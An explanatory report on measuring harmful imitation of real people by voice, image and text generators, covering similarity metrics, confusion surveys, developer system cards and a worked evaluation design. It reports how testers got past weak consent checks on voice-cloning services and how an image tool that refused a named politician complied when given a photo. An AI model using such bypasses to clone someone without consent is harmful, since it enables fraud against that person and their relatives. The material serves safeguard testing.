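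A model can be good at telling speakers apart without being good at judging how alike they sound. *Rethinking Automated Voice Similarity by Shifting from EER to Embedding Geometry* (2026) points out that people hear degrees of similarity, while the usual training task has only two answers, same or different. *Analyzing and Improving Speaker Similarity Assessment for Speech Synthesis* (Carbonneau, van Niekerk and colleagues, 2025) found that widely used models respond mainly to timbre and pitch range and neglect rhythm. Such a model could miss much of the resemblance David Greene noticed between his own voice and that of NotebookLM's host, which included the way he stresses words.

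Different models also use different scales. *An Exploration of ECAPA-TDNN and x-vector Speaker Representations in Zero-shot Multi-speaker TTS* (2025) scored the same synthetic speech with four models and warns against comparing the results across models. A score of 0.7 is hard to interpret without the model's name and its typical scores for real pairs.

### Sky and 600 actresses

The dispute over OpenAI's Sky voice shows why a score needs a comparison population. NPR's *Voice analysis shows striking similarity between Scarlett Johansson and ChatGPT* (2024) reports that Arizona State University researchers, at NPR's request, used several AI models to compare Sky with Johansson and about 600 other professional actresses. Johansson's voice was more similar to Sky than 98% of the other actresses' voices were.

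This is weaker evidence that Sky was a copy of Johansson than it sounds, because 2% of 600 is 12, so about a dozen actresses were at least as similar. The models often rated Anne Hathaway and Keri Russell above Johansson. Visar Berisha, who led the analysis, called the voices "similar but likely not identical". The researchers estimated that the two speakers' vocal tracts were the same length, but Sky's voice was slightly higher and less breathy.

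The ranking places Johansson in a small group of actresses who sound like Sky, but it doesn't explain why the public named her rather than Hathaway. That was probably partly because Johansson had voiced an AI in the film *Her*, and Sam Altman posted the single word "her" on the day of the release. Sky's voice came from a professional actress, so other actresses are a more demanding comparison than women in general. The most useful comparison would have been with that actress, but OpenAI would not identify her.

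IT Brew's *Synthetic media expert finds no voice match* (2024) reports a second analysis, in which Rijul Gupta, the chief executive of the deepfake-detection company DeepMedia, found no evidence of a match between Sky and Johansson. This result is compatible with the first, because a sound-alike can rank near the top of 600 actresses and still fail a test of whether two recordings come from one person.

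Forensic examiners combine similarity with rarity in a likelihood ratio:

$$\text{LR}=\frac{P(\text{evidence}\mid\text{same speaker})}{P(\text{evidence}\mid\text{another speaker from the relevant population})}.$$

Suppose 90% of pairs of recordings from the same speaker pass a threshold. If 2% of pairs from different speakers also pass, a match multiplies the odds that the speakers are the same person by 45. If 20% pass, it multiplies them by only 4.5. Yang and colleagues add that examiners now have to consider a third explanation, that someone generated the recording. A likelihood ratio can help establish where a voice came from, but it doesn't measure whether an audience recognises someone in it.

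### Thresholds that fail in both directions

Professional voice actors have a lot to lose from cloning, and their voices are unusually hard for software to tell apart. Kato (2026), in *A Geometry-Limited Identification Floor and Its Consequences for Voice-Clone Attribution*, collected about 63 hours of recordings by 1,168 Japanese voice actors, cloned the voices of 120 of them, and compared each clone with about 1,100 actors. The comparisons used two speaker-recognition models, one trained mainly on English speech and the other on Japanese voice actors. The table gives results for one cloning system. The lenient threshold makes false alarms and missed matches equally common for real recordings, while the strict one allows about 1% false alarms.

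| Model and threshold | Clones that match the actor they imitate | Clones whose best match is a different actor, above the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| English model, lenient | 68.2% | 19.0% |
| English model, strict | 14.2% | 0.3% |
| Voice-actor model, lenient | 81.8% | 1.5% |
| Voice-actor model, strict | 57.1% | 0.0% |

With the English model, a platform would either accuse the wrong actors or miss most of the clones. The voice-actor model is much better at both thresholds but still misses many clones.

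Part of the difficulty is that one actor performs many voices. Kato cites an experiment by Yamamoto and colleagues with ten actresses, in which the equal error rate was 2.6% when both recordings used the same character style and 25.1% when the styles differed. The choice of model also affects whose recordings are misidentified. The English model misidentified 24.5% of recordings by women and 6.3% of those by men, a gap that disappeared with the voice-actor model.

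Kato also cloned the voices of 65 freelance actors who were not in the comparison set, so any match was false. The English model matched about half of these clones to someone in the set. It did the same with the freelancers' real recordings, so the main cause was the number of similar voices in the set rather than the cloning.

### One voice against a million people

Suppose a tester compares one stock voice with recordings of a million people, using software with a false match rate of 1 in 10,000. If nobody's voice went into making it, the expected number of matches is

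$$1{,}000{,}000 \times \frac{1}{10{,}000}=100.$$

About a hundred people would match by chance. At a false match rate of 0.39%, the better of the two benchmark figures, about 3,900 would.

A rate of 1 in 10,000 is a reasonable illustration. Kato generated 60 voices from written descriptions alone and compared them with the same roughly 1,100 actors at the lenient threshold. Seven voices matched at least one actor on the voice-actor model, and ten did on the English model. Those are rates of at least one match per 9,400 comparisons and one per 6,600, respectively. The generator's developers have not disclosed its training data, so some matches could come from memorized recordings. But no voice matched an actor on both models, which makes coincidence more likely.

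Even a small group contains close matches if someone searches for them. *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (2024) reports an average similarity score of 0.6 between each of 220 speakers and the most similar other voice. In the voice-unlearning experiments, pairs of different people averaged 0.09, although the scores come from different models and are only loosely comparable.

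How strongly a match supports a claim of imitation depends on how the claimant was found. Suppose the company did copy one of the million people, and the software has a 90% chance of detecting it. The tester would then expect about 101 matches, and without other evidence, each matched person would have about a 0.9% chance of being the one copied.

Now suppose the company had tried to hire a particular singer, and that this alone makes the probability of imitation 1 in 20. A match multiplies the odds by 0.9/0.0001, or 9,000, which raises them from 1:19 to about 474:1, so the same score is now strong evidence. This calculation overstates the odds if the company hired another singer of the same age, accent and vocal type, because such a singer would match by chance more often than a random person.

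Someone who comes forward because friends noticed a likeness, as David Greene did, is in a weaker position than the singer, because listeners have in effect already searched for a match.

The same arithmetic applies when a developer screens a default voice before release. Almost no voice would pass a rule that rejects any match among a million people. With a list of the 2,000 best-known voices in a language, the expected number of chance matches per voice is 0.2, so about 18% of voices would be flagged. The developer could ask listeners whether they recognise the flagged voices and replace any that they do. But passing this screen doesn't show that a voice is unlike that of someone who isn't on the list, such as a local radio host. Screening with one model is also not enough, because Kato's two models flagged entirely different voices.

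### Recognising an artist in a picture

For faces, a face-recognition score works much like a speaker similarity score, and Verma and colleagues found that it agreed fairly well with people's ratings. Artistic style is harder to score because it has to be separated from the subject of the picture.

An early method scores resemblance by how often a model can identify the artist being imitated. In *Measuring the Success of Diffusion Models at Imitating Human Artists*, Casper, Guo and colleagues (2023) had Stable Diffusion 1.5 generate pictures from prompts of the form "Artwork from X" for 70 living digital artists. They then used CLIP, a model that scores how well a picture fits a caption, to match each picture to one of the 70 names or three generic labels. CLIP picked the artist named in the prompt 81.0% of the time. With 70 invented names, which should have no associated style, it picked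 the right name 8.6% of the time, compared with 1.4% for random guessing.

This is good evidence that the artists' names had a distinctive effect on the pictures, but weaker evidence that people would recognise the artists, because no people judged the pictures. Image generators also use encoders like CLIP to interpret prompts, so the model used as judge may share the generator's associations with a name. A second test avoided names by comparing one real work by each artist with the generated pictures. For 63 of the 70 artists, the work was significantly closer to imitations of that artist. But when the researchers assigned the real works to artists at random, the test still gave a significant result for about 16 of the 70, which is too many false positives for the test to be convincing alone.

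Moayeri, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Artistic Copyright Infringements in the Era of Text-to-Image Generative Models*, trained a classifier on real works. Their tool, ArtSavant, uses about 91,000 works by 372 artists. It identifies the artist of a single unseen work 72.8% of the time. Given a set of works, it names an artist only if it attributes at least half of them to that artist, and it correctly identifies 89.3% of the artists this way. Most of the artists it misses have styles close to someone else's. Palma il Giovane's work, for example, looks much like that of other Italian Renaissance painters.

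When Moayeri and colleagues applied the tool to pictures from three generators, about 20% of the artists appeared to be at risk of having their style copied. This doesn't show that imitation became rarer after the 2023 study, because the two studies used different artists, generators and standards for success.

To separate style from copying, ArtSavant's developers also prompted Stable Diffusion 2 with the titles of 1,500 works by Van Gogh and compared each picture with the original. Most pairs scored below 0.75 on an image-similarity measure, far from duplicates, so a test for near-copies would not flag them. Yet elements of Van Gogh's style appeared consistently in the pictures.

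Style descriptors give a graded score rather than a name. In *Investigating Style Similarity in Diffusion Models*, Somepalli, Gupta and colleagues trained a model on 511,921 pictures with 3,840 style tags. Training brings together the embeddings of pictures that share a tag, and those of flipped, rotated and resized versions of the same picture, which keep its style. The team left out blurring and colour changes because they alter style. They score a generated picture by comparing its embedding with the average embedding of an artist's real works.

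Somepalli and colleagues inspected pictures in the style of 96 artists and suggested that a score below 0.5 means the style is absent and one above 0.8 strongly indicates that it is present. These cut-offs are a hypothesis and are not based on measured error rates. In a test on real paintings by 1,119 artists, the nearest painting was by the same artist 64.6% of the time. That is far better than chance, but attributing a painting to the artist of its nearest match would still be wrong in more than a third of cases.

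*Identifying Prompted Artist Names from Generated Images* (Su, Shechtman and colleagues, 2025) has since tested these methods on a larger benchmark with more realistic prompts. The team generated or collected 1.95 million pictures, and the methods had to identify which of 110 artists' names had been in the prompt. No method exceeded 91% accuracy. All did worse on long prompts, where other instructions weaken the artist's style, and training on pictures from some generators did not improve results on others.

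Su and colleagues also tested two newer generators, Stable Diffusion 3.5 and Flux, and found that an artist's name often had little or no effect. The 2023 figure of 81% is therefore a poor guide to later models. Those models may still imitate an artist when the user describes the style instead of naming the artist, which a test that uses only names would miss.

The benchmark treats the artist named in the prompt as the correct answer, but a viewer would not always recognize that artist's style in the picture. If the name had no visible effect on the picture, a classifier that fails to guess it is marked wrong even though the picture doesn't resemble the artist's work.

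### Judging writing

Authorship classifiers can score resemblance in text, roughly as speaker-recognition models do for voices. Gupta and Ishihara used one to score imitations of Amazon reviewers. The alternative is to have a language model judge the passages, as in PSALM.

The two kinds of software can disagree sharply. Abbas (2025), in *Attribution Quality in AI-Generated Content*, gave both the opening of a text and two continuations, one by the original writer and one by a language model. One method chose the continuation whose style embedding was closer to the opening. The other asked GPT-4o which continuation was human. The table shows how often each was right when GPT-4o had also written the artificial continuation:

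| Type of text | Style embeddings | GPT-4o as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Fiction | 70% | 96% |
| Academic articles | 55% | 73% |
| News | 84% | 67% |
| Film and television scripts | 95% | 68% |
| Podcast transcripts | 100% | 33% |
| All six types, including blogs | 82% | 68% |

The GPT-4o judge did worse than chance on podcast transcripts, so someone who validated it on novels and then used it on speech would be badly misled. The experiment doesn't give error rates for imitation, because the judge had to pick the text a human wrote, not identify which named person a text sounded like. It does show that a judge of writing needs to be tested on the kind of text it will score.

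In *IMPersona*, Shi, Jimenez and colleagues (2025) built AI imitations of 12 people from those people's message histories and recruited 114 of their acquaintances as judges. Each judge chatted by text for three minutes and then decided whether the other party was an AI or the person they knew.

| Who was chatting | Judged to be the real person |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o, with a sample chat and stored memories | 5% |
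| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with the same help | 25% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned on 500 examples, with memories | 25% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned on the full history, with memories | 44% |
| The real person | 71% |

The last row shows that participants rejected the real person in 29% of chats, so a perfect imitation would score about 71%, not 100%. By that standard, the best imitation did well for a small model that cost less than $5 to fine-tune. All the models date from 2024, and newer ones may do better.

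Participants' accuracy depended significantly on how often they texted the person, but not on how close the two were. Even friends and siblings struggled if they seldom texted. Participants reliably identified the AI by asking about current events or the person's location. The score therefore combines style, personal knowledge and whether the model seems human, so a model could write exactly like someone and still fail because it didn't know about last night's football match.

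### Software, strangers and people who know the person

Each kind of judge bases its verdict on different information:

| Judge | What it compares | Common causes of error |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Measured features of the output and of samples | Missing features, unfamiliar recording conditions, a badly chosen threshold |
| Strangers | The output and a sample, side by side | Background sound, accent, no knowledge of how the person varies |
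| People who know the person | The output and their memory | Expectation, little experience of the person in that medium |

Developers often use strangers to test voice cloning because they are easy to recruit, but their answers depend on the instructions. Listeners in *VoiceStar* (2025) were told to consider recording conditions as well as timbre, accent and speaking style. *HeyGen Voice* (2026) reports that listeners marked a commercial system's clones down for similarity because the clones lacked the room sound and delivery of the original recordings. Against one competitor, the system's clones won only 22.7% of the decided votes on similarity. A friend who hears such a clone on the phone has no recording to compare it with and may not notice that the room sound is missing.

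Strangers can also be easy to convince. According to Yang and colleagues, listeners in the study of 220 speakers judged a clone and the real speaker to be the same person in about 80% of trials, and correctly identified a recording as AI-generated only about 60% of the time. The study also included pairs of different people with similar voices, which are needed to tell whether listeners recognise a voice or judge any two similar voices to be the same person.

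Familiarity with a voice helps listeners less than one might expect. Kato describes an experiment by Hayashi and colleagues with 798 viewers of an online performer who appears as an animated character. Viewers heard pairs of acted voices and judged whether both came from the same speaker. They did worse than guessing on unfamiliar voices and slightly better than guessing on pairs that included the performer. But in one pair that Kato's software separated easily, 56% accepted a different speaker as the same person. The results are preliminary because the experiment used one performer and one trial per condition.

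When judges disagree, the judgment of the audience through which the harm occurs matters most, so a deceived father's belief counts for more than a low similarity score. But only software can search millions of clips for a platform, and people can then check what it flags.

### Surveys of likely confusion

Trademark lawyers have long had to measure what customers believe. One common type of American survey is named after a 1976 dispute over the Eveready battery brand. Interviewers show people the disputed product, without mentioning the company that is suing, and ask who they think makes it and why. A control group sees a similar product without the disputed feature, and the researchers subtract that group's error rate to allow for guessing.

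The same design can test a synthetic voice. Suppose 200 regular listeners of a radio programme hear the voice and 200 others hear a different voice of the same age, sex and accent. Both groups answer an open question: "Who, if anyone, do you think is speaking?" If 22% of the first group and 4% of the second name the programme's host, the net figure is 18 percentage points. With groups of this size, the margin of error is about 6 percentage points.

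The control group is especially useful when a developer argues that a voice is generic. If listeners name the host whenever they hear a warm baritone reading the news, both groups will name the host at similar rates and the net figure will be close to zero. Listeners' reasons for their answers also help separate recognition of the voice from guesses based on the topic.

A survey's wording has to match the belief at issue. A listener may say a voice reminds her of a host without thinking it is his or that he approved its use. In Woody Allen's case against National Video, the judge treated these as different questions. A survey about endorsement should ask whether anyone approved the advertisement, and then who. Asking "Does this sound like Woody Allen?" would suggest his name to respondents and inflate the result.

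American courts have no fixed cut-off, but they have accepted net confusion rates of around 15% as support for a claim of confusion and often treat rates below 10% as evidence against one. These conventions come from brand disputes and may not suit other harms. For example, if 3% of a programme's 13 million listeners mistake a voice for the host's, the rate is well below 10%, but 390,000 people are mistaken.

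Surveys are least useful for measuring resemblance to people who aren't famous, because a national sample will not recognise them. To test whether a schoolgirl is recognisable in a fake picture, researchers would have to show it to her classmates, which would repeat the harm.

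## Designing an evaluation that would catch harmful imitation

Developers already test for some kinds of imitation, usually as part of a wider safety check. They publish the results in system cards or model cards, which describe a model's tests and safeguards but give few figures on the imitation of real people. Outside testers have looked mainly at whether voice-cloning services check for consent.

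### What developers measure

OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) covers voice models the company introduced in July 2026. It gives safety scores for eight kinds of content, including sexual material, self-harm and personal data, but none for impersonation. Red teamers, who try to make a model misbehave, did examine voice cloning and impersonation, and OpenAI describes the models as "policy-compliant by default" here. This result is encouraging because the red teamers worked without the finished product's filters. But OpenAI does not report how many attempts they made or whose voices they tried, so readers cannot calculate a failure rate.

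For images, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* does report a score that includes real people. Testers used prompts designed to produce forbidden pictures, and with one of the two models, 1.09% of the prompts led to a forbidden picture that the filters missed. The rate was 1.64% in the category "Other", which combines fabricated or compromising pictures of real people with religious satire and attempts to trick the model. If a tenth of the prompts in that category concerned real people, the failure rate for those prompts could be anything from zero to about 16%. Every prompt asked for something forbidden, so the test doesn't measure how often the system refuses reasonable requests.

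OpenAI measured both kinds of error for its video model in OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* (2025), but it separated out real people only for sexual content:

| Sexual content | Unsafe videos blocked | Acceptable videos allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Using a person's likeness | 98.40% | 97.60% |
| Not using a person's likeness | 96.04% | 96.20% |

A fake video of a doctor recommending useless pills would not count in either row. OpenAI tried to prevent such videos by blocking depictions of real people who had not opted in, but the card has no figure for how well this worked. By May 2026, 9to5Google was describing the Sora app as recently discontinued.

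Google's cards from the first half of 2026 contain less. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image* (2026) includes people's ratings of how well the model edits characters but no safety figures, and its list of safety policies does not mention impersonation. Google DeepMind's *Veo 3.1 Lite Model Card* states only that safety did not get worse compared with an earlier video model. The May version of Google DeepMind's *Gemini Omni Flash Model Card* (2026) has no safety figures either, but it says Google took the strong precaution of holding back the model's ability to change what people say in a video. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* lists cards dated September to November 2026 for models Google has released since.

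### Independent tests of voice cloning

In 2025 the non-profit Consumer Reports assessed six voice-cloning products. Its report *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?* concludes that four failed to take basic steps against unauthorised cloning. According to IT Brew's *Popular AI voice cloning softwares lack proper safeguards against misuse* (2025), the investigators used existing audio of one Consumer Reports employee, and those four services only made them tick a box confirming they had the right to clone the voice. NBC Miami reports that a fifth service required a live recording, which the investigators easily got around. The sixth required a spoken consent statement, which was harder to fake.

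Testing one employee's voice was enough to show that the tick-box was weak, because it works the same way for everyone. Measuring how often a stronger check fails, and whether it fails more often for some people than for others, would require many more voices.

The Consumer Federation of America's *Draft Complaint* (2026), which UCLA law students prepared, describes a test of Speechify, one of the four services. The testers cloned the voices of a private person and a public figure who had not licensed it, and they report that no safeguard stopped them. They also had the tool's voices read scripts from known scams, so they tested harmful use as well as access. The complaint argues for legal action against Speechify, but anyone with an account could check its main findings.

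### The harm, the audience and the routes

An evaluation of imitation should begin with a particular harm, because the harm determines whose recognition of the resemblance matters. The tester then has to check every way a resemblance can arise, whether from a name, a reference sample, a description or chance, because a safeguard against one may not cover another. Digital Camera World's *Google's AI refuses to generate deepfakes unless you give it a photo* describes an image tool that refused to draw a politician when the user named him but was more likely to comply when the user supplied a photograph. This was one person's experience with an older model, but a test that used only names would have missed the problem.

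### Famous, locally known and private people

Developers often protect famous people with special filters. Google Cloud's documentation for the video generator Veo lists a "Celebrity" filter that rejects realistic videos of prominent people. *TIME* found that Veo 3 generally refused to show recognisable public figures, according to a report in the AI Incident Database. Testers who tried only celebrities would learn how well the celebrity filter works, but not how the product treats someone who isn't famous, such as a schoolteacher.

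A good sample also includes people who are well known in one place, such as a regional newsreader or a head teacher. Many people can recognise them and their recordings may be easy to find online, but they are unlikely to be on a developer's list. The sample should include private people too, because relatives and colleagues can easily get their photographs. OpenAI's *Creating with Sora safely* explains that the company later let users animate pictures of family and friends once they had stated that everyone in the picture agreed. A test of such a feature should measure how often that statement is the only obstacle.

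Where possible, testers should choose people at random within each group, for example from a list of all local radio presenters. Otherwise they will tend to pick whoever comes to mind, and those are the people a developer is most likely to have thought of too.

### A control without the person's data

The sample should include some people who are absent from the training data. For a voice product, a tester could recruit people who have never published a recording and ask the developer to search the training data for them. The tester would then compare them with people of similar age, sex and accent whose recordings are online. If the product imitates both groups equally well, deleting people's recordings from the training data would probably not protect them.

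For prompts that name a person, invented names can serve as the control, as in the study of digital artists by Casper and colleagues. Retraining a model without certain people's data, as Kim and colleagues did with VoiceBox, is a cleaner control, but few testers could afford it for a large commercial model.

### Refusal, resemblance and harmful use

An attempt at harmful imitation succeeds only if the product accepts the request, the audience recognises the person, and the product allows the harmful use. The chance of success is therefore

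$$P(\text{harm possible})=P(\text{accepted})\times P(\text{recognised}\mid\text{accepted})\times P(\text{use allowed}\mid\text{accepted and recognised}).$$

A report should give each factor as well as their product. Suppose one voice tool refuses every unauthorised request, while another accepts them all but makes poor copies. Both score zero today, but the second will become dangerous as soon as its developer improves the quality of its copies.

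OpenAI's results for an earlier image model show how much a final score can conceal. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) compares the standard mode with a mode in which the model reasons before it draws. These figures cover all forbidden content, not just real people:

| | Standard mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures that broke the rules | 22.0% | 6.7% |
| Rule-breaking pictures that the filters missed | 3.9% | 12.5% |
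| All pictures that broke the rules and got through | 0.9% | 0.8% |

The final rates are almost equal, but the standard mode depends much more on its filters. Anyone who used it without them would get a forbidden picture more than a fifth of the time.

### Legitimate requests

A product that refuses everything would pass a test made up only of harmful requests. Testers therefore need to include requests that the product should accept:

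- a parody that comments on a politician
- a song in a genre, where the user gives an artist's name as shorthand
- a narrator's licensed copy of her own voice
- a synthetic voice for someone who is losing the ability to speak

It helps to pair acceptable requests with harmful ones that look similar. For example, a comedian might want a synthetic version of a minister's voice to boast about his tax policy, and a fraudster might want the same voice to announce the wrong election date. A filter that looks only for the minister's name will treat both requests alike. *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities*, a post about launch decisions for an AI product, acknowledges that news, satire and the interests of the person depicted can be hard to separate. Testers will disagree about some requests, and they should label those as disputed before they see how the product responds.

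Consent checks can also exclude the people who most need the product. Someone who has already lost her voice may have old recordings of it but cannot read a consent statement aloud.

### Choosing judges

The best judges of whether a voice or text imitates an individual are usually people who know that person, but recruiting them can bias their answers. If a man gives researchers his sister's phone number and they play her a man's voice, she may guess that it is his. Some relatives should therefore hear a similar voice as a control, as in a survey of likely confusion.

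When a model imitates a group, members of that group should judge whole sets of outputs, because a single output can't show whether the model makes them all seem alike. The tester should ask them two separate questions: whether the set is insulting, and whether it leaves out kinds of people they know. The tester should also compare the mix of opinions in the set with a survey of the group.

### A worked example

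Suppose a company sells a voice-cloning tool. A user uploads ten seconds of speech, passes a consent check and types the words for the clone to read. The company wants to know how easily a stranger could use the tool to imitate someone on the phone and ask that person's relative for money.

The testers recruit 300 adults: 100 famous, 100 locally known and 100 private. Half of the private volunteers have never published a recording. All 300 agree to let the testers clone their voices, and each refers three relatives who also agree to take part.

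A tester tries once to clone each volunteer's voice from a recording. The volunteer gives no further help, so the tester faces the consent check as a stranger would. If the attempt works, two of three relatives hear the cloned voice read a sentence about the weather over the phone. The third hears an unfamiliar synthetic voice read the same sentence. The tester asks each relative, "Who, if anyone, is speaking?" The testers also check whether the tool will read a scam script in the cloned voice, but they do not play that recording to the family.

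The results might look like this:

| | Famous | Locally known | Private |
|---|---|---|---|
| People tested | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Clones made without the person's help | 0 | 12 | 20 |
| Clones that both relatives recognised | 0 | 10 | 17 |
| Recognised clones that also read the scam script | 0 | 9 | 16 |

The overall failure rate is 25 in 300, or about 8%, which is misleading because it understates the rate for private people, which is 16% (95% confidence interval about 10% to 24%). A test of famous people alone would have found nothing wrong. The tool also reads the scam script in nearly every recognised voice, so its filter for harmful text is almost useless.

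Suppose three of the 32 relatives who heard the unfamiliar voice named the volunteer. If relatives guess independently, two would both guess correctly about 1% of the time, so guessing would account for very little of the recognition. Requiring both relatives to recognize the voice is a strict test, because a real caller has to convince only one.

The 20 clones of private people are split evenly between people with published recordings and people without. The tool therefore doesn't seem to need any earlier data about a person, although groups of 50 are too small to rule out a moderate difference.

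The testers also make 100 legitimate requests:

| Request | Made | Refused |
|---|---|---|
| People cloning their own voices | 60 | 2 |
| Narrators' licensed voices, requested by a publisher | 20 | 3 |
| People who have lost their voices, using old recordings | 20 | 14 |

The consent check stops most patients but lets through a fifth of the attempts to imitate private people. The company could tighten the check for everyone and add another way for patients to prove who they are, perhaps through a clinic.

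The published report should include all of these numbers, the version of the tool, the date and the exact questions the relatives answered. It should also describe how the testers recruited the volunteers, because people who agree to have their voices cloned may differ from those who refuse.

### What a clean result allows

Suppose the company repairs the consent check, and the testers repeat the evaluation with 300 new people and find no failures. If the true failure rate is $p$ and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in 300 is $(1-p)^{300}$. A tester who wants 95% confidence finds the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

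$$(1-p)^{300}=0.05,\qquad p=1-0.05^{1/300}\approx 1\%.$$

A true failure rate of about 1% is still compatible with a test that finds no failures. If users make a million unauthorised attempts, about 10,000 would succeed at that rate. To lower the limit to 0.1%, the testers would need about 3,000 trials without a failure.

The 1% limit also applies only to a population with the same mix of people as the sample. The sample included 100 private people, and finding no failures among them is still consistent with a failure rate of up to about 3% for private people.

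Repeated attempts on the same person add less information than attempts on new people. If testers try 30 people ten times each, and all ten attempts on each person end the same way, the 300 attempts are effectively 30 trials, and the limit rises to nearly 10%. In practice, attempts on one person are partly independent, so the limit would lie somewhere between 1% and 10%. Testers should therefore spend their budget on more people before more prompts.

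The 300 trials are a sample of the methods the testers knew, so no calculation based on them covers methods nobody tried. Fraudsters share new methods and can retry. If each independent attempt has a 1% chance of success, someone who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

### Default voices

Testers look for harmful imitation by asking the tool for it and counting refusals. These trials would not reveal that one of the tool's stock voices sounds like a real radio host. The tool uses the stock voice to answer any prompt, even a request for a cake recipe, so it can produce the resemblance without receiving a request for imitation that it could refuse. Running 300 prompts through one stock voice doesn't help, because they amount to a single trial of whether that voice resembles a real person's.

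A safeguard that OpenAI described in 2024 has the same limitation. The company allowed GPT-4o to speak only in preset voices made with actors. It also built a classifier that stops the output if the voice changes, partly because the model had on rare occasions started to speak in a voice like the user's. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) reports that in English the classifier caught every meaningful change and that 96% of its alarms were correct. But if a preset voice resembles somebody, the classifier will miss the resemblance, because it only checks whether the output departs from the preset.

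To catch a model imitating a user unprompted, an evaluation needs ordinary conversations rather than hostile prompts. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Audio Model Card* warns that a live translation model may get stuck on one voice when several people talk quickly, which could put one speaker's words into another's voice. A tester could find this by recording translated meetings between volunteers and checking whose voice is used for each speaker's words.

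A developer can screen stock voices before release, first with software and then with listeners, but this is a poor way to catch resemblances to people with small audiences. Suppose one adult in 10,000 knows a local host's voice well enough to recognise it. A random panel of 500 listeners has about a 5% chance of including one of them. If a million people then use the product, about 100 of them will be able to recognise the host.

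### A complaints channel

Those 100 users can tell the developer what the panel missed if they have a way to report it. David Greene learned of the NotebookLM voice when a former colleague wrote to him. A useful reporting channel would let the person imitated, or anyone who recognises them, complain without proving anything about the training data. *Is This Real?*, a September 2026 post on a blog of the American law firm Wiley, recommends that companies consider testing before and after release, as well as procedures for answering claims about unauthorised synthetic media.

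When a voice draws a complaint, the developer could survey listeners who know the complainant and offer users a different default in the meantime. Withdrawing every such voice would be unfair to actors who naturally sound like someone famous. The developer should also publish how many complaints it received and what it did about them, because otherwise outsiders couldn't tell whether there were no complaints or the developer rejected them all.

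Complaints can also expose a bad rule. After Sora 2's release, users made inappropriate videos of well-known people who had not opted out. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI tightens guardrails around celebrity deepfakes* reports that OpenAI then required celebrities to opt in. But the change came only after the videos had appeared, and people who are not celebrities may have much more trouble getting a company's attention.

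### Testing creates imitations of real people

An evaluation like this one produces the kind of voice clones it is meant to prevent. Volunteers can consent to being cloned, but their consent should specify which texts the clones will read, who will listen, and when the testers will delete the clones. Volunteers should also be able to withdraw. Testers should keep the recordings off the internet, where someone could reuse them.

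Some tests should stop before the product makes anything. To find out whether an image editor will sexualise a photograph, a tester can submit pictures of consenting adults and record only whether the tool accepts the request, if the developer can halt the process at that point. Stopping there loses little information about resemblance, because an edited photograph usually keeps the person's face.

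### Nobody can list private people in advance

A developer cannot put every private person on a list of protected faces and voices, but an evaluation can test the safeguard on a sample of people, just as an opinion poll questions a sample of voters. The sample needs to be varied enough to show whether the safeguard works for people of different ages, accents and languages.

The safeguard, however, has to work for people nobody has listed, which is a reason to check whether the user is authorised to imitate someone rather than filter particular names. For example, Google makes people record themselves speaking a series of numbers before they can create a video avatar of themselves, according to eWeek's *Google’s Gemini Omni Wants to ‘Create Anything’ From AI Video Prompts*. A stranger is unlikely to have a recording of the person saying the right numbers, but a tester should try to pass the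 check with a cloned voice.

### Registers carry their own risks

Blocking a voice requires a sample of it, even with a method such as TruS that needs no further training. Protecting millions of people this way would require a register of their voices and faces. Someone who stole the register could use it to identify or imitate people, and victims can't change their faces as they would a stolen password. People who distrust technology companies would be the least likely to join, so they would be the least protected.

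Companies are already building smaller collections for other reasons. Google, for example, lets users verify and manage their avatar in their Google account (Google Workspace Updates, *Cast yourself in AI video clips using your personal avatar*, 2026). Such a collection could also help a company recognise when someone else uploads the same face, but people who signed up to make videos have not necessarily agreed to this use.

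A voluntary register makes most sense for people who are often imitated, such as actors and politicians, whose faces and voices are already public. For everyone else, a consent check reveals much less, because the developer can delete the sample after making its decision.

### Harm depends on what happens after release

Evaluators cannot predict every use before release, and a person's consent does not always protect them. Willison, a programmer who blogs about AI, quotes the journalist Katie Notopoulos, who had allowed any Sora user to put her in a video. A stranger made one in which she appeared pregnant, and she realised from the stranger's other videos that it was fetish content. In a test, the same video might have passed as innocent because she had consented to appear. Willison doubts that any classifier could protect people from this kind of misuse.

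Testers measure opportunities for harm rather than harm itself, but their results are still useful. A tool that lets strangers clone 20% of private voices gives fraudsters more opportunities than one that lets them clone 1%, whatever either tool's users do. When context determines whether a use is harmful, developers have to rely on monitoring, complaints, and letting people see and remove the videos in which they appear.

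### What the law counts as recognisable

A tester who wants to know how strong a resemblance has to be can borrow wording from several laws, though none of them gives a number:

| Law | What makes a person recognisable | Status |
|---|---|---|
| California Civil Code, section 3344 | A viewer can reasonably tell with the naked eye that the photograph shows the person who is complaining | In force |
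| Tennessee's ELVIS Act | The voice is readily identifiable and attributable to a particular person, whether it is real or simulated | In force since July 2024 |
| TAKE IT DOWN Act (US), on intimate pictures | The picture shows the person's face or another distinguishing feature, and a reasonable viewer could not tell a fake from a genuine picture | Signed in May 2025, with removal duties for platforms from May 2026 |
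| EU AI Act, on labelling deepfakes | The content resembles existing people and would falsely appear authentic | Adopted in 2024, with labelling duties due from August 2026 |
| NO FAKES Act (US) | A highly realistic replica is readily identifiable as a person's voice or likeness | A bill introduced in April 2025, which lapses in January 2027 unless enacted by then |

The Tennessee definition is the most useful for testing voices. It covers simulations and depends on whether the voice identifies someone, so the tester doesn't have to know what was in the training data. But it doesn't specify who must identify the person, or how many people must. For the phone scam, "readily identifiable" could mean that most relatives name the volunteer without a hint, and that few name the volunteer when they hear a stranger.

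A tester who follows the TAKE IT DOWN Act and the EU AI Act has to check both whether viewers can recognize the person shown and whether they would believe the picture is real. For intimate pictures, recognition should count on its own, because even an obvious fake can humiliate someone.
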